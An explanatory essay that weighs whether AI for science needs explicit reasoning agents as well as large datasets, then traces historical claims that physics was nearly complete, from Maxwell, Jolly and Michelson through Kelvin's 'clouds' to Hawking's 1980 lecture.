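# Whether AI needs explicit reasoning as well as large datasets to make scientific discoveries, and the history of predictions that science is complete

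## The claim that AI for science needs reasoning, and the terms it uses

Scientists use artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. Some train a model on a large collection of measurements to predict the results of new ones. The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Others connect a language model to databases, software and sometimes laboratory equipment, and have it work through a research problem step by step. Researchers disagree about which approach will produce more discoveries, and about whether a model that predicts well has understood anything.

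Eric Schmidt and Suhas Mahesh argued in *AI for science needs reasoning, not just data* (MIT Technology Review, August 2026) that AlphaFold is a poor template for most of science and that AI agents will do more to speed up research. The word "template" came from Google DeepMind, where Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), writing in *AlphaFold* five years after AlphaFold 2, called the system "the template for how AI can accelerate all of science to digital speed".

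### The argument of Schmidt and Mahesh

The argument starts with the fact that few other fields have a dataset comparable to the one AlphaFold learned from. That dataset, the Protein Data Bank, is an archive of roughly 170,000 measured protein structures that took 53 years to assemble. Investors have nonetheless put billions of dollars into startups that build foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) for biology, chemistry and materials.

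Cost and poor coordination explain part of the shortage, and companies keep some data to themselves. Schmidt and Mahesh add that most experiments do not repeat well enough, an obstacle they think people discuss too little. Cell lines drift, chemicals contain impurities, and laboratory humidity changes. Consistent datasets would need new kinds of measurement, and Schmidt and Mahesh expect most fields to wait decades for the conditions that AlphaFold had. They make exceptions for weather forecasting, much of genomics and a few areas of chemistry.

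Schmidt and Mahesh next argue that scientists have always had to manage without perfect data. A biologist looking for a drug target calculates how a molecule might fit a protein, looks at known structures, simulates how the molecules move, and runs a few binding tests. The skill lies in deciding how far to trust each result. They write that no software could do this until recently, but agents now can. Their main example is Google's Co-Scientist, a group of cooperating agents that arrived at the same hypothesis about antibiotic resistance as a London laboratory whose paper was still unpublished.

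They also predict that agents will make research easier to reproduce because they log every step, that laboratories will retain more of what their members know, and that testing an idea will become quicker than arguing about it. They concede that agents still invent facts, judge inconsistently and cannot run unsupervised for long, but expect these problems to disappear.

The premises about data are stronger than the conclusion about agents. A program can follow the same steps as a biologist and still weigh the evidence badly, so the resemblance does not show how good the program is. The point about reproducibility also fits poorly with the rest of the essay. A complete log would let another laboratory repeat an agent's analysis exactly, but the experiment may still give a different result if the cell lines have drifted since.

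Schmidt and Mahesh have a stake in the question. Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011, and in 2024 he and his wife Wendy co-founded Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds AI for science. Mahesh leads the AI for Science work at the philanthropy's AI Center. Schmidt Sciences (2025) announced more than $18 million in fellowships for projects that include building "AI scientists". Schmidt also backed FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory with the same aim. Its head, Sam Rodriques, thanked him by name in the launch announcement, *Announcing FutureHouse* (Rodriques, 2023). Schmidt's interest is also partly commercial. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed him among the investors in Periodic Labs, a startup that aims to automate research and had just raised $300 million.

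Not all of these interests favour the same approach, however. The philanthropy's programme *AI for Actionable Matter Modeling* funds methods that learn from very large simulation datasets, which is much closer to AlphaFold than to an agent. Nine months before the essay, Mahesh (2025) asked in a set of slides, *Braver, Newer Science*, how to create "the AlphaFold moment" for weather, materials simulation and drug discovery. The barriers he listed included the cost of about 100,000 experiments and systems, such as the surfaces of catalysts, where nobody can gather good data. He has since proposed a different remedy for largely the same problems.

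Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already promoting the same remedy six months earlier, with agents for the unglamorous work between discoveries, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). Google DeepMind does not clearly oppose the idea, since Pushmeet Kohli, who co-wrote the "template" essay, describes the rise of agents as a broader transformation now under way (Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*).

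### The terms, and the example of the tides

Much of the disagreement depends on what people mean by words such as "reasoning" and "understanding", which they use loosely. Tide prediction is a useful example for defining these words, because people made good tide tables long before they had a good theory of tides.

In the eighteenth century, a Liverpool harbour-master named Hutchinson recorded the tides day and night for more than twenty years. A clergyman named Holden used four years of these observations to make tide tables. William Whewell, the Victorian historian of science, judged the tables "remarkably accurate" and said that tables of this kind came from secret methods, which some families handed down from father to son as property. According to Whewell, the makers found regularities in a long record and did not need Newton's theory of gravity. A *data-driven model*, such as a neural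 network trained on Hutchinson's notebooks, similarly learns to predict outcomes from many examples, without anyone giving it the laws that produce them.

The tables offered *prediction*, which means saying correctly what will be observed, such as that high water will reach a certain mark at 11.40 tomorrow. An *explanation* is an account of why something happens that also shows what would change it. Tides are very long waves that the pull of the Moon and Sun drives through the oceans, and the shape and depth of a coast affect how high they rise. An engineer can use that account to work out what a barrage across the river would do to high water upstream. The old table can't show this, because every figure in it comes from the river without a barrage. Building the barrage would be an *intervention*, which means deliberately setting a quantity instead of observing it.

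*Understanding* is the ability to use a theory to explain things and to see its consequences in new cases without calculating each one. Someone who understands tides can see at once that a garden pond has no noticeable tide, and that the sea rises highest around new and full moon, when the Moon and Sun pull along the same line.

Whewell drew a similar distinction between the "laws of phenomena" and the "laws of causation", but he did not think less of the first. He criticised mathematicians for trying to perfect their theory of tides before anyone had established the regularities it had to explain. He noted that in the rest of astronomy the regularities had come first. On this view, a data-driven model may be an early stage of a science, and it would be odd to criticise it for not yet explaining causes.

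*Explicit reasoning* means reaching a conclusion through stated intermediate steps that someone can inspect, check and revise. In 1953 the sea flooded parts of the Norfolk coast. An oceanographer might have reasoned as follows. The water stood well above the height in the table. The table allows only for the Moon and Sun. There had been a gale and very low air pressure, and both can raise the sea against a coast. The excess was therefore probably a storm surge, and in that case gauges at neighbouring ports should show it too. A colleague could challenge any of these steps, and the last of them is a test. (Tide and Time, a website on the history of tidal science in Liverpool, confirms that the cause was a large surge at high tide.)

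A *research agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools. It plans steps, acts, reads the results and continues. Given the Norfolk flood, an agent might fetch the gauge and pressure records, simulate the North Sea with and without the storm, compare both simulations with the gauge records, and drop the surge hypothesis if neither matched. Engineers call the agent's language model the *base model*, and they use *scaffold* for the program that prompts the model and passes its requests to the tools.

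Agents and data-driven models can therefore be used together. An agent can consult a tide table or AlphaFold, as a person can. In FutureHouse's own plans, language-model agents form a layer above predictive models and use them as tools. An agent's base model has also learned from an enormous quantity of text, so the agent depends on data even if it uses no specialised scientific dataset.

Tide tables themselves soon became a mixture. *A Journey Through Tides* (2023) describes practical tables for northern European ports that grew out of a general table by the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli and combined theory with measurement, so Whewell may have drawn his line too sharply. The mixture is plainer in the harmonic method of the 1860s, which Woodworth (2020), in *Tide prediction machines at the Liverpool Tidal Institute*, sets out. It treats the height of the tide at time t as a sum of waves:

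h(t) = h₁ cos(ω₁t − g₁) + h₂ cos(ω₂t − g₂) + …

The speeds ω depend on the motions of the Moon and Sun, so they come from astronomy and are the same for every port. The sizes h and the delays g come from each port's own tide gauge. Several dozen terms give good accuracy at most places in the open ocean. The older method relied more on the record and needed long runs of data, such as those from London or Liverpool. It worked less well for India and Australia because their tides follow a different daily pattern. The harmonic method could work with a year of data or less because its users had put some knowledge into the formula. Estuaries remained difficult no matter how many terms they added.

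Carla Gomes, a computer scientist at Cornell University, builds AI systems on much the same principle. Her group's networks for identifying crystals learn from X-ray measurements, but they must also obey Bragg's law, which relates the angle of a diffracted X-ray to the spacing of the atoms. *Knowledge-Centric AI for Scientific Discovery* (Gomes, 2026) reports that one of these networks worked out the crystal structures in a family of bismuth, copper and vanadium oxides, which human experts had been unable to do. Gomes calls this reasoning, which is a wider use of the word because the network satisfies the rules during training and does not produce a chain of steps that anyone can check.

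### Three claims that people run together

The statement that AI for science needs reasoning can mean at least three things:

(a) in principle, data alone cannot give understanding;

(b) in practice, most fields lack the data;

(c) systems that reason explicitly discover more.

Schmidt and Mahesh defend (b) and (c). Their argument doesn't depend on (a), and they barely discuss it. They accept that AlphaFold was a profound advance and expect similar advances wherever the data are good enough.

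Gomes comes closest to (a). She calls it "misguided" to believe that enough data can fully replace knowledge. She argues that data-driven models mostly fill gaps between the examples they have seen, whereas Newton's laws came from observations on Earth and turned out to hold for the planets. She also asserts (b) by describing many scientific fields as short of data and rich in knowledge. (Schmidt Sciences partly funded her work, so her support for the position is not wholly independent.) The obvious reply to (a) is that abstract reasoning may emerge by itself in a large enough model trained on sufficiently varied data. *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery* (2025) states this reply fairly but leans against it.

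If that reply is correct, a model trained on tide gauges from every coast in the world, with records from before and after many harbours and barrages were built, might learn how tides respond to the shape of a coast. It could then answer the engineer's question about the barrage, and (a) would be false. But if only a few dozen gauges existed, nobody could train such a model, and (b) would still be true. It is also possible for (a) to be true and (b) false. Liverpool had ample records for predicting its own tides, and a supporter of (a) would still deny that Holden's tables contained any understanding of them.

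Even good evidence that data is scarce is therefore not evidence of a limit in principle. Scarcity also depends on the method. One year of records from a port was too little for the older way of making tide tables but enough for the harmonic method. So (b) could become less true in a given field without any new experiments, if someone found a method that needed fewer examples.

Claim (c) does not follow from either of the others. A field may lack the data to train a model like AlphaFold, and every agent tried on it may fail too. Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, argues that biologists are now learning, as AI researchers did in the previous decade, that their own expertise was getting in the way and that progress came from letting more powerful computers take over. His argument counts more against building knowledge into a model, as Gomes does, than against agents,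 which choose their own steps, but it still suggests that (c) could be wrong.

Only experiments can settle (c). A fair experiment would give an agent and a data-driven model the same problem, data and budget, and count the findings that a laboratory later confirmed. It would also run the agent with its tools but without the intermediate steps, because the tools alone might explain its results. Counting hypotheses would not be enough, because, as Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) point out, AI systems already generate them far faster than anyone can verify them. The paper identifies verification as the bottleneck.

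Few such comparisons exist in the laboratory sciences. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". She contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can check a candidate solution almost instantly and at almost no cost. A biological test is slow and expensive, and often provides only part of the information the researcher wanted. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence for (c) in biology.

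The physicists Albert Michelson and Stephen Hawking each suggested that physics was nearly finished. Schmidt and Mahesh open their essay with these predictions because they see the same confidence in people's current hopes for AlphaFold. The comparison matters to all three claims because a theory or model can agree with every measurement made so far and still leave out something nobody has measured.

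## Who said that physics was nearly complete

Besides Michelson and Hawking, James Clerk Maxwell, Philipp von Jolly, Lord Kelvin, Max Born and Paul Dirac are also said to have announced the end of physics. Michelson's quotation is genuine but usually cut short, Jolly's and Born's are second-hand, Maxwell's states a view that he was rejecting, and nobody has found Kelvin's in anything he wrote.

### Maxwell and Jolly in the 1870s

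In October 1871 Cambridge was about to build a physics laboratory, and Maxwell, whose theory unified electricity and magnetism, had to explain why a university of mathematicians should want one. In his *Introductory Lecture on Experimental Physics*, Maxwell (1871) rejected the opinion that physics was nearly complete, though his description of it, read alone, sounds like his own view. Because modern experiments consist mainly of measurements, he said, "the opinion seems to have got abroad" that physicists would soon know all the great constants approximately and have nothing left to do but "carry on these measurements to another place of decimals". He said that if this were true, the laboratory would belong with the country's workshops and not in the university, but that "we have no right to think thus of the unsearchable riches of creation".

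Maxwell's argument came from the history of magnetism. Earlier in the century the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss had organised observers across Europe to record the position of a suspended magnet at agreed times. Each observer's readings were useful only when combined with the rest. Together they revealed changes that follow the Sun and Moon, sudden magnetic storms, and a slow drift of the magnetic poles that nobody could explain. People who had worked with cruder instruments had hardly suspected any of this. Maxwell's lecture is evidence that the "decimals" view was in circulation by 1871, but he did not say who held it.

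Jolly, a professor of physics in Munich, apparently did think that physics was nearly complete. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (Montambaux, 2026) quotes a lecture that Max Planck gave in Munich on 1 December 1924, in which Planck recalled asking Jolly about the prospects of physics some fifty years earlier, when he was starting to study it. Jolly described physics as "a highly developed, nearly fully matured science", now that it had the principle of the conservation of energy. He said there might still be a speck or a bubble to examine in some corner, but theoretical physics was approaching the completeness that geometry had had for centuries.

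In the passage that Montambaux quotes, Jolly only describes the state of physics, and readers have to infer any discouragement. In the popular version, he told Planck not to go into the field. The physicist Steven Weinberg repeated this, writing that Jolly "urged him against" studying science. Planck was also recalling a conversation from half a century earlier, and his own work had since done more than almost anyone's to prove Jolly wrong, which may have made his account more dramatic. Jolly's comparison with geometry was unfortunate because mathematicians had already worked out alternatives to Euclid's geometry, one of which Einstein later needed for his theory of gravity.

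### Michelson and the sixth place of decimals

Michelson's statements are much better documented, because he published them. He was an experimenter who specialised in extremely precise measurements of light, and in 1894 he was head of physics at the new University of Chicago. On 2 July he gave an address there, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, which opens with a warning that it is never safe to say the future holds no marvels greater than those of the past. But he thought it probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established", and he expected progress to come chiefly from applying them rigorously. He cited an unnamed "eminent physicist" as saying that the future truths of physics were to be found in the sixth place of decimals.

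He was partly arguing for equipment. He said that a thousandth of an inch had not mattered outside science twenty years earlier, but an error of that size could now ruin an engine. Students needed a laboratory with modern instruments to get results without an immense waste of time.

Nobody has identified the eminent physicist. Robert Millikan, who was in the audience, guessed that it was Kelvin, and his guess may have helped attach the idea to Kelvin's name. Montambaux doubts that it was Kelvin and suggests Maxwell. If it was Maxwell, the remark would be a fair summary of his argument about magnetism that better measurement leads to new discoveries.

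Michelson put the claim more strongly in a book of lectures, *Light Waves and Their Uses* (1903). He wrote that physicists had already found all the "more important fundamental laws and facts" of their science, and that the chance of new discoveries ever supplanting them was "exceedingly remote". People usually end the quotation there, but Michelson went on to qualify it. Most laws have apparent exceptions, he explained, especially under extreme experimental conditions, and studying those exceptions almost always leads to new facts and laws.

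Michelson gave several examples. Urbain Le Verrier noticed small irregularities in the motion of Uranus, which led to the discovery of Neptune. Lord Rayleigh found that nitrogen from the air was about half of one per cent heavier than nitrogen from chemicals, a difference much larger than one in the sixth decimal place. It turned out to come from argon, a then unknown gas in the air. Montambaux concludes that the passage is far from negative, since Michelson was telling his audience where to look for discoveries.

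This reading is fair to Michelson's purpose but gives too little weight to his expectation that the exceptions would lead "not to the overthrow of the law" but to some further fact that explained them. All his examples fit that expectation. Newton's law of gravity, for instance, survived the irregularities in Uranus's orbit because another planet, Neptune, was causing them.

Mercury is the counterexample. Kragh (2014) notes in *A Sense of Crisis* that astronomers had known since the late 1850s that Newton's law did not quite account for Mercury's motion. Le Verrier had studied this discrepancy too, and he again proposed unseen matter, this time closer to the Sun, but nobody found it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's law. An astronomer in 1903 knew of two planets that had strayed slightly from their calculated paths, but the measurements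 did not show that one case called for a new planet and the other for a new theory of gravity.

Michelson had produced a similar case himself. Physicists believed that light was a wave in the ether, a substance filling all space, and in 1887 he and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it but found none. In 1902, according to Kragh, Michelson looked forward to a single theory that would explain all physical phenomena as motions of the ether. So he thought theorists still had work to do. Three years later, Einstein's special theory of relativity explained the 1887 result without the ether, and physicists soon abandoned the idea.

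A physicist's blog post, *In Defense of Lord Kelvin, Michelson, and the Physics of Decimals*, defends Michelson in another way. It argues that most of physics, and even more of the rest of science, consists of working out what known principles imply. Physicists still can't calculate exactly how quarks are distributed inside a proton, although they have the equations. The physicist would rather know all the consequences of the known laws than have a quantum theory of gravity. This is a good defence of the work that Michelson recommended, but not of his forecast. He thought that most of the underlying principles were already in place, and relativity and quantum mechanics were still to come.

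### Kelvin's two clouds

The most famous quotation is "There is nothing new to be discovered in physics now", followed by a remark that only more precise measurement remains. Writers usually say that Kelvin, the leading British physicist of the Victorian period, said this to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in 1900. *Kelvin's clouds* (Passon, 2021) reports that the line is not in the lecture Kelvin gave that year or in any of his other writings. Weinberg had also failed to find it in Kelvin's collected speeches, though a friend told him that it was widely quoted at Cambridge in the late 1940s. It is probably a garbled version of something Michelson said.

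Kelvin's actual lecture took place at the Royal Institution in London on 27 April 1900. The printed version, *Nineteenth century clouds over the dynamical theory of heat and light* (Kelvin, 1901), begins with two clouds that obscured the theory that heat and light are forms of motion. One concerned the ether, which had to behave like an elastic solid to carry light, yet the Earth moves through it at 30 kilometres a second without noticeable resistance. Kelvin suggested that ether and matter could occupy the same space. This removed the resistance but conflicted with the result of Michelson and Morley's experiment, in which he could see no flaw. A possible explanation, which George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz had each proposed, was that moving objects shrink slightly in the direction of motion, in this case by about one part in a hundred million. Kelvin called the suggestion brilliant but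 still judged the cloud "very dense".

Kelvin's other cloud was the equipartition theorem, which he called the Maxwell-Boltzmann doctrine. Textbooks usually describe it as black-body radiation, the light that a hot object emits, but Kelvin did not mention that. Passon found this mistake in twelve of thirteen accounts of the lecture in textbooks and popular science. Louis de Broglie, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, made the same mistake in his doctoral thesis in the mid-1920s.

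#### The heat capacity of a gas

The problem that Kelvin did discuss concerns the molar heat capacity of a gas, C, which is the energy needed to warm one mole by one degree, here at constant volume. According to the equipartition theorem, the energy of a gas divides equally among all the independent ways its molecules can hold energy. Each of these adds R/2 to C, where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin (J/mol K).

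A nitrogen molecule consists of two atoms. It can travel in three directions and rotate about two axes, which makes five ways of holding energy. The atoms can also vibrate along the line that joins them. The vibration counts twice, because it involves both the motion of the atoms and the stretching of the bond. The total is seven, so the theory gives

C = 7 × R/2 = 29.1 J/mol K

Experiments gave a value close to

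C = 5 × R/2 = 20.8 J/mol K

Physicists got the experimental value from the speed of sound. Newton's formula for that speed ignores the fact that air warms up when a sound wave compresses it. At freezing point it gives about 280 metres a second, while the true speed is about 331. The square of the ratio of these speeds, usually written γ, depends on the heat capacity:

γ = 1 + R/C

The values 331 and 280 give a γ of about 1.40. Seven ways of holding energy would make γ 1.29, and five would make it 1.40. Kelvin made the same comparison for air and found that γ − 1 was 0.406, while the theorem allowed at most 0.2857 for a gas of two-atom molecules. He said the difference was enough to "absolutely disprove" the doctrine.

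Rayleigh had explained a few months earlier why one could not leave out the vibration and treat the molecule as a rigid dumb-bell. The equipartition theorem applies however stiff the bond is, so collisions will eventually give the vibration its full share of the energy. There was also direct evidence that atoms had internal motions, since each gas gives out light at many distinct frequencies. This was true even of helium and mercury vapour, whose single atoms had the heat capacity that the theory predicted for simple particles. If equipartition held for these internal motions, both gases should have absorbed far more heat than they did.

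#### Why the answer required quantum theory

In classical mechanics, a vibration can have any amount of energy, so a stiff bond can always gain a little more. In quantum theory, a vibration of frequency ν can gain energy only in whole units of hν, where h is Planck's constant. Stiffer bonds vibrate faster, so their units are larger. If the unit is much larger than the energy of a typical collision, about kT (where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature), hardly any molecules will start to vibrate.

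Einstein worked out the consequences for solids in 1907, and the same reasoning applies to a gas. A vibration adds this amount to the molar heat capacity:

C(vibration) = R x² eˣ / (eˣ − 1)², where x = hν/kT

For nitrogen, hν/k is about 3,400 kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, x is a little over 11 and vibration adds only about 0.01 J/mol K to the heat capacity. Roughly one molecule in 80,000 has any vibrational energy above the minimum. The heat capacity is therefore almost exactly 5R/2, as the experiments showed. At 3,400 kelvin the formula gives a vibrational contribution of 92 per cent of R, which brings the total close to the classical 7R/2. Rotation needs much smaller units of energy, so nitrogen molecules rotate freely at room temperature.

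Many physicists found this hard to accept. According to Montambaux, Rayleigh wrote to the first Solvay Congress, a 1911 meeting of leading physicists in Brussels, that the explanation seemed truly paradoxical to him. He understood it correctly but doubted that it could be an accurate picture of reality.

Planck introduced the units while working on radiation, not heat capacities. On 7 October 1900, the experimenter Heinrich Rubens told him that new measurements of radiation disagreed with the accepted formula at low frequencies. Twelve days later Planck presented a formula that fitted, and in December he justified it by assuming that energy is exchanged in units. Michelson could have cited the radiation measurements as an example, since careful work had shown an exception to a law, but the explanation eventually changed mechanics itself.

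#### How far Kelvin foresaw this

Passon points out that Kelvin never called the clouds small or played down the threat they posed. Montambaux goes further and calls the lecture visionary. Kelvin certainly picked two problems that mattered, but his remedy for the heat problem was much less far-sighted, because he wanted to keep the mechanics and give up the theorem.

Kelvin had his assistant, William Anderson, calculate more than five thousand collisions to show that equipartition fails. In one calculation, the last atom in a row was shut in a small cage that its neighbour could enter. If the theorem held, the two atoms should have had the same average energy. Anderson first picked the neighbour's speeds by drawing slips of paper from a bowl, but the slips did not mix well enough, so he used shuffled cards instead. After 300 collisions, the neighbour's energies added up to 2.41 times those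 of the caged atom. Physicists who simulate gases on computers now credit Kelvin with the first calculation of this type.

On the last page of the printed lecture, Kelvin wrote that the simplest way out was to "deny the conclusion" of the theorem, and so to lose sight of the cloud at the beginning of the twentieth century. This sounds more confident than his modern defenders suggest. *Nineteenth and Twentieth Century Clouds Over the Twenty-First Century Virtual Observatory* describes how Kelvin accepted the mechanics and questioned the statistics, but Planck and Einstein found that the mechanics needed changing.

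### How common the belief was around 1900

Even if Kelvin had declared physics finished, his view would have been poor evidence of what his colleagues thought. He was 75, and by then many of them saw him as the last prominent defender of the idea that everything in physics is mechanical. He reprinted the lecture in a book in 1904, and Passon quotes a historian who called the response "polite indifference".

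The world had only about 1,200 to 1,500 academic physicists at the time. Kragh writes that some of them believed their science was essentially complete, but that this was "hardly the generally held view". He describes a lively argument about the foundations of physics during the 1890s. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald wanted to replace matter with energy as the basic concept and denied that atoms were real. In 1896 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo argued that the laws of mechanics could not account for the one-way flow of heat from hot to cold. Other physicists hoped to derive mechanics from electromagnetism.

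The heat capacity of gases also worried physicists who had no wish to overturn established physics. Maxwell noticed that the measured values conflicted with the molecular theory when he first worked on it, around 1860, and in 1875 he called this the greatest difficulty the theory had yet met. Stacey (2021), in *On Feynman's Discussion of Classical Physics Failing at Specific Heat*, adds the Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, who raised the problem in 1886, and the American Josiah Willard Gibbs. In 1901 Gibbs warned that anyone who relied on hypotheses about the constitution of matter was "building on an insecure foundation".

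Richard Feynman had used the same puzzle in his 1960s physics lectures to argue against the legend. He suspected that someone had once said only decimal places remained, and that others had copied it. But he also said that James Jeans discussed the puzzle in about 1890, when Jeans was roughly thirteen. Stacey wrote to the editors in 2013, and they corrected the passage.

Unlike Kragh, Weinberg thought complacency was widespread, though not universal, in the late nineteenth century. Apart from Michelson, his examples were Jolly and a story of Millikan's. In 1894 Millikan shared a New York flat with four other graduate students, who teased him for sticking to a "finished" subject. One of the four was studying medicine and the others sociology and political science, so the story shows that physics had this reputation among outsiders. Kragh's evidence comes from what physicists were writing,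 so it is the better guide to their opinions.

Some of the people who were dissatisfied with the existing foundations of physics, and thought it far from complete, were working on what they hoped would be its final form. Ostwald presented his theory of energy as the scientific world view of the future. Kelvin proposed in 1867 that atoms were vortices in the ether, and his followers spent two decades trying to explain gravity, light and chemistry this way.

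### Born and Dirac in the late 1920s

By 1928 physicists had quantum mechanics, and Dirac had found an equation for the electron that agreed with special relativity. Born, who led the Göttingen group that had helped create quantum mechanics, is supposed to have told some visiting scientists that "physics, as we know it, will be over in six months". The story comes from Hawking, who explains in *Black Holes and Baby Universes and Other Essays* that people expected to find a similar equation for the proton, the only other particle then thought to be elementary. The discovery of the neutron and of nuclear forces ended this hope.

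Hawking's story is weaker evidence than Planck's memory of Jolly. Planck was present at the conversation he described, whereas Hawking was born in 1942, told the story about fifty years after the event, and gave no source for it. The remark may be accurate, and its reasoning was sensible enough if there were only two particles to explain, but the evidence for it is weaker than for a statement Michelson published under his own name.

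Dirac's claim of 1929 was more limited. In Hawking's version, Dirac pointed out that his equation was the basis of "most of physics and all of chemistry". The claim concerned the laws that govern ordinary matter, excluding the nucleus and gravity. Knowing these laws also did not mean that physicists could calculate their consequences exactly. Hawking noted that they could solve the equation exactly only for hydrogen, which has a single electron, and had to use approximations for everything else.

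Dirac's claim has held up best of those on the list. Chemists still base their calculations on the quantum mechanics of electrons. Like Kelvin's remarks, though, the claim has grown in the retelling. When Hawking quoted Dirac again in 2002, it had expanded to cover most of physics and all of chemistry and biology.

### Hawking's lecture of 1980

When Hawking took up the Lucasian professorship at Cambridge on 29 April 1980, his inaugural lecture, "Is the End in Sight for Theoretical Physics?", discussed whether physicists might reach a complete theory in the not-too-distant future, "say, by the end of the century". He immediately added that such predictions require great caution, because physicists had thought they were close at least twice before. One of his two examples was Born. The other was a belief at the start of the twentieth century that continuum mechanics could explain everything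 once people had measured enough coefficients. That belief resembles the legend about decimals more than the disputes Kragh describes.

Hawking concluded that there were grounds for "cautious optimism" that some of his audience would live to see a complete theory. *Hawking on the end of theoretical physics* (Johnston, 2018) sums up his answer as "maybe".

Hawking would consider physics complete when it had a consistent theory that covered all the forces and described every possible observation. The theory should explain how the universe began as well as the laws it follows, and it should not contain numbers, such as the masses of particles, that physicists could adjust to fit the data. He did not expect it to predict everything in practice, remarking that scientists already knew the equations behind biology but had not managed to turn human behaviour into a branch of applied mathematics.

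Hawking was optimistic because physicists had recently combined electromagnetism with the weak nuclear force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, and had a promising theory of the strong force that holds nuclei together. Gravity was the obstacle, because attempts to describe it with quantum theory gave infinite answers. His best hope was supergravity, in which every type of particle has partners of other types. The contributions from partners have opposite signs, so the infinities might cancel, but he said that nobody yet knew whether they all did.

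The largest version, called N = 8 supergravity, contains a fixed set of particles. Physicists classify particles by their spin, a property that corresponds roughly to rotation and comes in whole or half units:

| Spin | Number of particles |
|---|---|
| 2 (the graviton, which carries gravity) | 1 |
| 3/2 | 8 |
| 1 | 28 |
| 1/2 | 56 |
| 0 | 70 |

The particles that carry the other forces have spin 1. The theory contained 28 spin-1 particles, but its symmetry fixes how they are related to one another, and the twelve known carriers do not fit that pattern. The theory could account for all the carriers of the strong force, but for only two of the four in the combined theory of electromagnetism and the weak force. Hawking proposed that many of the observed particles, including quarks, were really composites of the N = 8 particles. He admitted that no foreseeable accelerator would be powerful enough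 to check this directly.

He also asked whether an ultimate theory exists at all, and listed three possibilities:

1. There is a complete unified theory.
2. There is an endless series of theories, each of which predicts more than the one before it.
3. There is no theory, and beyond a certain point observations are arbitrary.

He thought that quantum mechanics had dealt with the last of these by making unpredictability part of the theory. He thought an endless series was unlikely because gravity should set a limit. At energies of about 10²⁸ electronvolts, space and time should stop being smooth, so there would be no further layers. The remaining possibility was a complete theory, and N = 8 supergravity was the only candidate in sight. Accepting this argument took a good deal of faith, since experiments had reached only about 10¹⁰ electronvolts. Hawking acknowledged that it might seem naive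 to expect only one or two new layers of structure in such a gap.

He ended the lecture on what he called a slightly alarmist note. Computers were useful in research, he said, but still needed people to direct them. If they kept improving at the same rate, he thought they might well "take over altogether" in his field. Theoretical physicists could then be nearing their end, even if their subject was not.

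Some of his expectations were correct. In 1983 the CERN laboratory in Geneva found the W and Z particles that the theory of the weak force required. But the more ambitious theories that added the strong force predicted that protons would decay, with a lifetime of around 10³¹ years. Experiments have since shown that the lifetime must be more than a thousand times longer, if protons decay at all.

Supergravity lost its position for a less decisive reason. Hawking (2002), in *Godel and the End of Physics*, says that people suddenly stopped believing in 1985 that its infinities would cancel, although nobody had shown that they didn't. He joked that a good graduate student would need 300 years to do the calculation and might make a mistake on page two. They changed their minds because Edward Witten, a leading theorist, had declared string theory the true quantum theory of gravity and supergravity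 only an approximation to it. Physicists later concluded that both belong to a larger structure called M-theory, for which they have no single formulation.

Hawking had meanwhile kept repeating his claim. White (2002) writes in *Stephen Hawking* that the claim became something of a cliché among physicists in the 1980s, and that ten years later the end looked no closer. The public did not always hear the caution in the lecture. In his talk *The End of Physics?*, Horgan (2025), the journalist who wrote *The End of Science*, remembers Hawking saying that physics was on the verge of a final theory. In the late 1990s, Hawking conceded in *The Theory of Everything* that physicists would probably miss his date.

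In 2002 Hawking gave up the idea that physics would be completed, as well as the date he had predicted for it. He said he had once been among those who would be disappointed if there were no ultimate theory with a finite number of principles, "but I have changed my mind". He now expected the search never to end, and was glad of it.

Hawking's reason was an analogy with a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that can be listed by a definite procedure leaves some true statements unprovable. His proof uses a statement that refers to itself. Hawking argued that physics also refers to itself, because physicists and their theories are part of the universe they describe. He also argued that storing information takes energy, and too much energy in one place collapses into a black hole, so no region can hold unlimited detail, although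 existing versions of M-theory assumed that it could.

The analogy does not show that the list of laws is endless. The Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of squares, has a complete set of rules that fits into a few lines, yet mathematicians have proved that no method can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. A universe could likewise have a short, complete set of laws and some questions that nobody can answer from them. Hawking's limit on information is a stronger point, but it mainly restricts how precisely someone inside the universe could predict its future. Physicists might still find all the laws, even if they could never calculate everything that follows from them.

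## What it would mean for science to be complete, and what the failed predictions show

Someone who says that a science is complete, or soon will be, may mean any of five things:

1. Scientists know all the fundamental laws.
2. They have worked out everything that follows from those laws.
3. They have answered every question they are able to answer.
4. Only minor discoveries remain.
5. Human scientists have no work left.

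Chess illustrates these differences. White writes that Martin Rees and other cosmologists compare a theory of everything to the rules of chess, which a beginner learns long before becoming a grandmaster. Players have known all the rules for well over a century, but nobody has worked out everything that follows from them. Computers have found the best play for every position with up to seven pieces, but a game starts with 32 and can reach roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. The rules also don't explain historical events, such as why Boris Spassky lost his world title in 1972. Computers have played better than the best humans for about twenty years, yet people still play and study the game.

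The physicists who spoke about the end of their subject between the 1870s and 1980 were mostly talking about laws:

| Claim | What would be complete | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Jolly, 1870s, as Planck remembered it | Nearly all the laws, with minor discoveries left | Relativity and quantum mechanics |
| Michelson, 1894 and 1903 | The more important laws, with discoveries left among the exceptions | Relativity and quantum mechanics |
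| Born, late 1920s, as Hawking told it | All the laws, within six months | The neutron and nuclear forces |
| Dirac, 1929 | The laws behind chemistry and most of physics | Still holds for chemistry |
| Hawking, 1980 | Possibly all the laws, by 2000 | No complete theory, and he gave up the idea in 2002 |

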